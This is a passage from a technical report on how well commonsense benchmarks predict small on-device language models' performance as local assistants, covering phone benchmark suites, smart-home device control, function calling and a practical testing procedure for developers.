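The most favourable result comes from Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. They paid more than 2,000 people to compare answers from Llama 2 chat models with answers from GPT-3.5, then measured how well the ratings correlated with scores on 160 benchmarks. HellaSwag, ARC and PIQA were among the benchmarks that correlated best with the ratings, while SocialIQA had little or no correlation.

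But the study covered only four models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. People mostly preferred the larger ones, so any benchmark whose scores rise with size would have produced a similar ranking. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so if 160 tests ranked them at random, about seven would match the human order exactly. The results therefore give little indication of which of two 2-billion-parameter models people would prefer.

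Thirteen of the models that Maimon and colleagues studied had Arena ratings. The factors that include HellaSwag and BoolQ correlated well with those ratings, while models that did well on QNLI's factor tended to have lower ratings. The BoolQ result disagrees with the 0.37 correlation in *MixEval*, and with so few models neither result is precise. The plain average of all 44 task scores correlated with the ratings at about 0.86, compared with 0.73 for the average of the eight factors.

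The choice of questions in a test may matter more than whether the questions have faults. Ni and colleagues collected queries that people had posted on the web and, for each one, picked the most similar question from a pool of 18 benchmarks. Models' scores on the questions picked from BoolQ, PIQA and SocialIQA had correlations with Arena ratings more than 40% higher than their scores on the full benchmarks did. Some of the improvement may come from their scoring, since they had the models write answers and used GPT-3.5 to read them, while the original scores came from leaderboards. Most of their models were also far too large for a phone. A developer could still try picking the benchmark questions that most resemble what users ask.

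## How well the scores predict the work of a local assistant

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of the seven scores predicts how well a model works as a local assistant, though developers have sometimes assumed a link. In 2023, *MobileVLM* argued that high scores on PIQA, HellaSwag and the knowledge test MMLU made its language models more suitable for later uses such as instruction tuning. Among the few small models that have both benchmark scores and results on assistant tasks, some are only a few points apart on HellaSwag but very far apart at calling functions, and a model with lower commonsense scores can be the better assistant.

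### What an assistant has to produce

The examples in this table are invented, except for the chicken coop and the air conditioner.

| Task | Example request | What a good answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Follow precise instructions | "Describe the flat in exactly 50 words" | Text that meets every stated condition |
| Call an app function | "Wake me at seven" | The name of one function, with the right time in a form the phone can run |
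| Decline when nothing fits | "Turn on the bedroom AC", in a home without one | No action, and perhaps a question |
| Produce structured output | Count the birds in a picture of a chicken coop | A number in the field where the software expects it |
| Answer from the user's documents | "When does my lease end?" | The date in the lease, or a statement that the lease gives none |
| Summarise | "What did I miss in this thread?" | A short text with nothing false and nothing important missing |
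| Rewrite | "Make this message more polite" | The same meaning in a different tone |
| Admit ignorance | "Who won our village chess cup in 1987?" | "I don't know" |

In the seven tests, a model only ranks given answers, one of which is always right. It can't lose points for writing in the wrong format, acting when it should refuse, or taking too long.

Simple requests may never reach the language model. *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes how this works in Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling the lights, locks and sensors in a house. By default, a rule-based assistant handles commands such as "Turn on the kitchen light" and passes on only what it can't interpret, such as "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" A language model used this way mostly gets vague requests, so a test made of clear commands would overstate how useful it is.

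### How testers now score phone models

In August 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a set of tests for models that fit on a phone, which it describes in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026). A model qualifies if it needs no more than 8 GB of memory after quantisation. The company tests builds of 4 bits or fewer and averages five scores:

- BFCL (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) tests function calling.
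- IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.
- AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and whether a model admits ignorance.
- GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.
- MATH-500 has competition mathematics problems.

None of the seven benchmarks is among the five tests that Artificial Analysis' live results page, *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, still used in December 2026. MLPerf Mobile v6.0, an Android benchmarking app that MLCommons (2026) released in June, also leaves out all seven. It uses IFEval and a short version of MMLU.

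Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* explains the scoring. The BFCL part has 640 tasks of three kinds, and each kind counts for a third of the score:

1. In 200 tasks, the model chooses the right function from several and fills in its arguments.
2. In another 200, it completes a job over several turns, and the program checks the calls and the final result.
3. In the other 240, none of the available functions fits, and the model has to decline.

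A call that the phone's software couldn't execute counts as a failure, even if a person could see what the model meant. A model that never called a function would still score 33%, because it would be right on all tasks of the third kind.

IFBench has 294 prompts with conditions that a program can check, such as word counts and formatting rules. A reply counts as correct only if it meets every condition in the prompt. The best model that ran on an iPhone 17 Pro at launch scored 59%, so it broke at least one condition in about four replies out of ten.

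AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on subjects from law to software engineering. Half the score is accuracy. The other half is the non-hallucination rate, which measures how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one:

$$\text{non-hallucination} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions not answered correctly}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 10 of 100 questions correctly. One gives 18 wrong answers and declines the other 72, so its rate is 1 − 18/90, or 80%. The other gives 60 wrong answers and declines 30, so its rate is 33%. Accuracy alone would not distinguish them, since both score 10%.

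The combined score rewards caution heavily. A model that declined every question would get 0% for accuracy and 100% for non-hallucination, an average of 50. The highest accuracy in the launch results was 15%, so a model with a non-hallucination rate of 79% averaged at most 47. It therefore makes sense for developers to read accuracy and non-hallucination separately.

GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 make up two-fifths of the overall average, although few people use a phone assistant for graduate-level chemistry. The set is closer to assistant work than the seven benchmarks, but it doesn't test summarising, rewriting or answering questions from the user's documents.

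### Equal averages, different models

Two models shared first place at launch with an average of 63. LFM2.5-2.6B had a non-hallucination rate of 79%, and Nanbeige4.2-3B had 33%. That difference alone is worth 4.6 points of the average, so Nanbeige must have scored higher on other tests. It was one of the best models at calling functions (76% on BFCL), while LFM2.5-2.6B was the best at following instructions. LFM2.5-2.6B would probably be safer for an app that answers factual questions, and Nanbeige might be better for an app that mainly operates other apps.

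Time changes the ranking even more. The main results allow each model 16,000 tokens for the prompt and answer together. Artificial Analysis also calculated scores with each answer cut off at the number of tokens that an iPhone 17 Pro can generate in a minute:

| Model | Average, 16,000-token limit | Average, one-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 18 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 61 | 14 |
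| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 47 |

Nanbeige generates 14 tokens a second on that phone, or about 850 a minute, so it usually runs out of time before it finishes reasoning. LFM2.5-8B-A1B is much faster because it activates only about a billion of its parameters for each token. A log-likelihood test can't show whether a model is too slow to finish its reasoning.

The speeds come from *Pipette*, a measuring tool from Liquid AI, which also makes the LFM models. Artificial Analysis ran the five tests itself and checked Liquid AI's method, which reduces the concern about a conflict of interest.

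### A small model in a mobile game

*Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes the use of two small models in a real app, an Android word-guessing game called Palabrita in Portuguese, English and Spanish. Oliveira spent five days in April 2026 building it around Gemma 4 E2B, which has about 2.6 billion parameters, and Qwen3, which has 0.6 billion.

In the first design, the model wrote complete puzzles. Each had a secret word, a category, a difficulty rating and five hints, all in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. These were the main failures:

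| Failure | How often | What Oliveira did |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting marks around the JSON, which stopped the app from reading it | Most early replies, then 20–30% after the prompt forbade them | Wrote code to strip the marks |
| Field names in Portuguese or Spanish instead of English | Common with Qwen3 | Wrote code to recognise each field by its type |
| Words of the wrong length | 30–50% of early replies, then 10–15% after stronger prompts | Told the model why its word had failed and asked again |
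| Repetitive or irrelevant hints in long sessions | After about three puzzles with Qwen3 and five to seven with Gemma | Started a new session every five puzzles |
| Slow replies | 15–30 seconds per puzzle | Asked for much less text |

Some replies were in perfect format but still useless. One hint for the word "gato" (cat) said that a gato is a common pet.

Oliveira kept making the model's job smaller. In the final version, the app takes the word from a prepared list, and the model writes three short hints about it in one or two seconds. If the model fails, the app shows stock hints, such as the number of letters, so the game still works.

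The smaller job worked better partly because its replies had fewer parts to get wrong. If a model gets each part right 85% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a seven-part reply is entirely right 32% of the time ($0.85^7$) and a two-part reply is entirely right 72% of the time. The 85% is illustrative and real mistakes probably aren't independent, but a reply with fewer parts is still more likely to be entirely right.

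In other researchers' tests, Qwen3 0.6B answered about three-quarters of ARC's school science questions correctly. That score did not indicate that the model would translate field names or miscount letters. Oliveira's evidence is limited to one developer, one app and mostly one phone. The percentages are estimates from development, not a controlled experiment, but they still help show which failures to look for.

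### Controlling devices in a home

Smart-home control offers the best chance to compare the two kinds of score, because researchers have tested several small models on it. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou et al., 2026) tested nine models on Wactorz, an open-source system that uses language models to run Home Assistant. The 280 test cases came from a real house and a real office, and covered the five kinds of call that Wactorz makes to a language model, from sorting requests to writing code.

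Two of the nine models, Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, also have the commonsense scores that Chen and colleagues measured:

| Test | Qwen3.5 0.8B | Qwen3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 54.9 | 65.9 |
| PIQA | 71.3 | 74.7 |
| SocialIQA | 42.1 | 43.5 |
| WinoGrande | 59.9 | 64.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| BoolQ | 74.6 | 69.4 |
| Smart home: sort the request into one of four types | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| Smart home: choose the device action | 33.6 | 62.1 |
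| Smart home: plan an automation | 8.0 | 30.0 |

The larger model is better on five of the six benchmarks and on all three smart-home tasks, but the gaps differ in size. The two models are 3.4 points apart on PIQA and 28.5 points apart at choosing a device action. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, and the benchmark scores come from 16-bit base models, while the smart-home results come from 4-bit builds in a working system.

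A larger model from the same family breaks the pattern. Qwen3.5 4B scored 50.9% on device actions, worse than the 2B model. The reason becomes clear when the 77 requests that the system could carry out are separated from the 39 that it couldn't, such as a request for a device that only the other building had. The counts below partly come from the published percentages:

| Model | All 116 requests | Right action, out of 77 | Correct refusal, out of 39 |
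|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 33.6% | 0 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 62.1% | 59 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.9% | 20 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 56.0% | 60 | 5 |

Qwen3.5 0.8B gave the same empty reply to all 116 requests, so its perfect record of refusals doesn't show that it can tell which requests to refuse. The 4B model refused too often, but it was right on 20 of the 21 requests where it acted. The 2B and Gemma models usually acted whether or not the device existed, which could be dangerous with a door lock. None of the seven benchmarks measures this, because none gives a model the option of refusing.

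Prompt length may be part of the difficulty. The prompt for device actions averaged 28,122 tokens because it lists every device in the building, whereas a BoolQ passage averages 108. Kasnesis and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of length from the difficulty of finding the exact device.

Developers can restrict a model's output to devices that exist, but that doesn't solve the problem either. When the models wrongly acted on impossible requests, 53 of their 70 commands (76%) already named a real device in the building, but not the one the user wanted.

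### Turning device control into a ranking task

Ranking listed options can work well for an assistant designed around it. In *Trail*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) begin by showing how ordinary small models fail. They gave three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, a description of a home with two lights and the request "turn off the light". All three turned off the living-room light instead of refusing or asking which light the user meant.

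Their own system uses a model with 4 billion parameters that scores options instead of writing commands:

1. It scores the rooms in the home and picks the most probable one.
2. It does the same for the devices in that room, and then for the things that device can do.
3. Each list also includes "none", which takes some of the probability if nothing fits.
4. The system multiplies the probabilities of the three choices and refuses if the result is below 0.27.

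The confidence in a request $s$ is therefore

$$c(s) = p(r \mid s) \times p(d \mid s, r) \times p(o \mid s, r, d)$$

where $r$, $d$ and $o$ are the room, device and operation. With invented numbers, a clear request might give 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.81, and the system acts. "Turn off the light" might give 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.26, because the model divides its probability between two rooms and "none". The system then refuses.

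Masood and colleagues compared this ranking system with a fine-tuned model of the same size that writes its commands. The writing model was more accurate on familiar kinds of request, scoring 89.7% to the ranking system's 86.2%. When the researchers changed the homes or the way the system describes them, the writing model's accuracy fell to 69.8%, while the ranking system scored 85.3%. The gap was widest when the system lacked information it needed and should have refused. The ranking system refused in 88.5% of these cases and the writing model in 24.5%.

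The researchers trained the ranking system on 100,000 decisions about homes, so it isn't an ordinary small model, and they didn't test it on any of the seven benchmarks. But their design shows that assistant work, like the benchmarks, can involve ranking options. The benchmarks differ from assistant work because they have no "none" option and no penalty for confident mistakes.

Liquid AI's home-assistant example similarly gives a model that writes function calls an extra function, "intent_unclear", to use whenever a request is ambiguous or the home can't carry it out.

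Systems with many steps can introduce failures of their own. According to *AdaHome* (2026), a small model running one such system could keep calling preparatory tools, such as one that checks what a device can do, without ever operating the device.

### Calling functions on a phone

Training for a task can matter much more than general ability. FunctionGemma is a version of Gemma 3 270M that Google trained to call functions. The small base model scores only 41.4% on HellaSwag and 53.7% on WinoGrande. Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma model card* reports 63.5% on the BFCL tasks where the model chooses between several functions, and 73.7% on the tasks where it should decline to call any.

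Google DeepMind also tested FunctionGemma on Mobile Actions, a dataset of phone commands such as "Turn on the flashlight". The model scored 58% as released and 85% after fine-tuning on that dataset.

Gemma 3 1B is almost four times as large and far better on HellaSwag. In *BFCL Model comparison*, one developer's table of results, it gets 2.2% on single-step function calls, while Llama 3.2 1B gets 37.9% and Qwen3 0.6B gets 68.6%. Chizhov and colleagues found Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B only about three points apart on HellaSwag, so those scores give almost no indication of the 36-point gap in function calling.

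The table is weak evidence because it comes from one person and gives few details of the tests. Gemma also received its function descriptions as ordinary text in the prompt, while the other models used their built-in function-calling format. Its 2.2% may reflect badly formatted calls more than poor choices, though an app still couldn't use those calls.

An older result supports this. In 2024 Liu and colleagues reported that MobileLLM, with 345 million parameters, matched the much larger Llama 2 7B at calling functions. MobileLLM scored 57.6% on WinoGrande, while Gevers and colleagues later measured 69% for Llama 2 7B.

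### Documents and summaries

There is much less evidence about documents and summaries. *MobiBench* (Hariharan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) ran small models on two laptops using RepLiQA, a set of questions about documents that describe invented people and places. A model can't answer these from memory, so RepLiQA tests reading more directly than BoolQ does.

Gemma 1B answered 14.3% of the RepLiQA questions correctly on the laptop with a graphics card and 23.1% on the other laptop. The same model should score about the same on both, so the settings or the answer checking probably differed. On SciQ, a four-option science test, it scored 6.9% and 4.7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Such low scores almost certainly mean the program often failed to recognise the model's answers.

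The summary scores are no more helpful. Hariharan and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in a summary with those in a reference summary. Gemma 1B and TinyLlama both scored 0.8417 on the graphics card, though two different models would rarely agree to four decimal places. The published tables also list 233 correct answers out of 996 on MMLU for both, so one model's results may have ended up in the other's table. Even without such an error, BERTScore can give a high score to a summary that gets a name or number wrong, the mistake a user would care about most.

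### The nearest task for each benchmark

Each of the seven benchmarks has something in common with an assistant task. All the links in this table are plausible but untested.

| Benchmark | Nearest assistant task | What the benchmark leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answering a yes/no question from the user's document | Noticing that the document doesn't contain the answer |
| QNLI | Finding the note or paragraph that answers a question | Searching through hundreds of paragraphs |
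| PIQA | Working out what would achieve a practical goal | Recognising that no available option would work |
| HellaSwag | Writing text that makes sense | Following a request about content, length or tone |
| SocialIQA | Rewriting a message to suit its reader | Writing anything |
| ARC-Easy | Answering factual questions without a connection | Admitting ignorance |
| WinoGrande | Working out what "it" means in "now turn it off" | References to something earlier in the conversation |

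BoolQ and QNLI are closest in content to a local assistant's work, since both involve finding answers in a text. A comparison would be easy to run, for example by scoring 20 small models on BoolQ with and without the passages and then on RepLiQA. To include QNLI, a developer would first have to score the models on it.

PIQA relates to requests that state a goal and leave the assistant to find the means. The *Trail* system handled 99.4% of fully specified commands but 70.3% of requests that named only the desired result, such as making a room more comfortable. No one has checked whether models with better PIQA scores do better on such requests.

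Schaeffer and colleagues' four-model study of human ratings gives HellaSwag some indirect support, but SocialIQA did poorly in it. None of the assistant tests described here covers rewriting messages, the task SocialIQA would most naturally predict, so that link can't yet be checked.

ARC-Easy and AA-Omniscience both measure stored facts, but AA-Omniscience is much harder. The best phone models score above 95% on ARC-Easy, while none scored above 15% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience at launch. A high ARC-Easy score therefore doesn't show whether a model can answer the more obscure questions that people ask, or whether it will guess when it doesn't know the answer.

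WinoGrande is less like a local assistant's work than it seems, because the device that "it" refers to in "now turn it off" is usually named in an earlier message. Masood and colleagues tested requests that depend on earlier ones through pronouns, device nicknames or remembered preferences. A fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model got 42.5% of them right, even with the whole conversation in its prompt. Their system got 75.6%, partly by listing the devices from the last three turns and choosing among them or "none of these". That choice resembles a WinoGrande question with an extra option, so WinoGrande might predict performance on it better than performance on free conversation.

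### Choosing a model for a particular device

A developer can use the seven benchmarks to reject broken models with little effort, then test the rest on real requests. The developer of a home voice assistant read many benchmark results, tried the models, and concluded in *Surprising things I learned putting together a home brain* (2026) that nothing replaces testing the actual task. The following procedure uses both steps.

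1. **Drop the broken builds.** Score each candidate on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy in the continuation format. Reject a model that is close to chance on both. Compare a quantised build with its 16-bit original, too. Rahimov's seven models lost at most about 5% of their HellaSwag scores at 4 bits, so a much larger drop suggests a damaged file or wrong settings. Don't use these scores to rank the models that pass, since chat tuning alone can lower ARC-Easy by more than 20 points.

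2. **Collect about 200 real requests.** Take them from the people who will use the assistant, with their permission, and keep the vague and misspelled ones. Leave out any that simple rules will handle before the model sees them. Include about 60 that the assistant should refuse or question, such as requests for missing devices and questions that the user's documents can't answer.

3. **Decide what counts as right before running anything.** For a function call, that means the exact function and arguments, with no extra actions. For structured output, the app's own code must be able to read it. For summaries and rewritten messages, a person should check for false statements, missing points and changes of meaning.

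4. **Test the exact build.** Use the same quantised file, chat template, prompt and software that the phone will use, on the phone itself if possible. Include the real list of functions or devices, and stop each answer at the longest time a user would wait.

5. **Report the failures separately.** Count wrong actions, wrongful refusals, unreadable output and answers that ran out of time. An average would make the overcautious Qwen3.5 4B and the reckless Gemma 4 E2B look much alike.

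6. **Compare the models request by request.** At 80% accuracy, 200 requests give a margin of about 5.5 points either way, and the 60 refusals alone give about 10. A paired comparison is more precise. If one model alone is right on 24 requests and the other alone on 10, the lead is 7 points and the paired margin is 5.6, so the lead is probably real. Smaller gaps need more requests, or the developer can choose the faster model.

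7. **Try the winner in the running app.** Kasnesis and colleagues had a person judge 46 cases on the live smart-home system and found problems that their offline test couldn't reveal. In one, the generated code was correct, but a fault in the surrounding software made every count come out as zero. Changing from a data-centre model to a local one for device actions cost one success in 26 cases, close to the four-point loss that the offline test had predicted, though 26 cases can't confirm a gap that small.

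8. **Keep the requests and run them again after every change.** A new prompt, model version or quantised file can change the result, and so can an update to the software that runs the model. Add the requests that fail in daily use, but keep some aside that nobody uses to adjust the prompt. Otherwise the developer's own test will slowly develop the same problem as a public benchmark whose questions have leaked.
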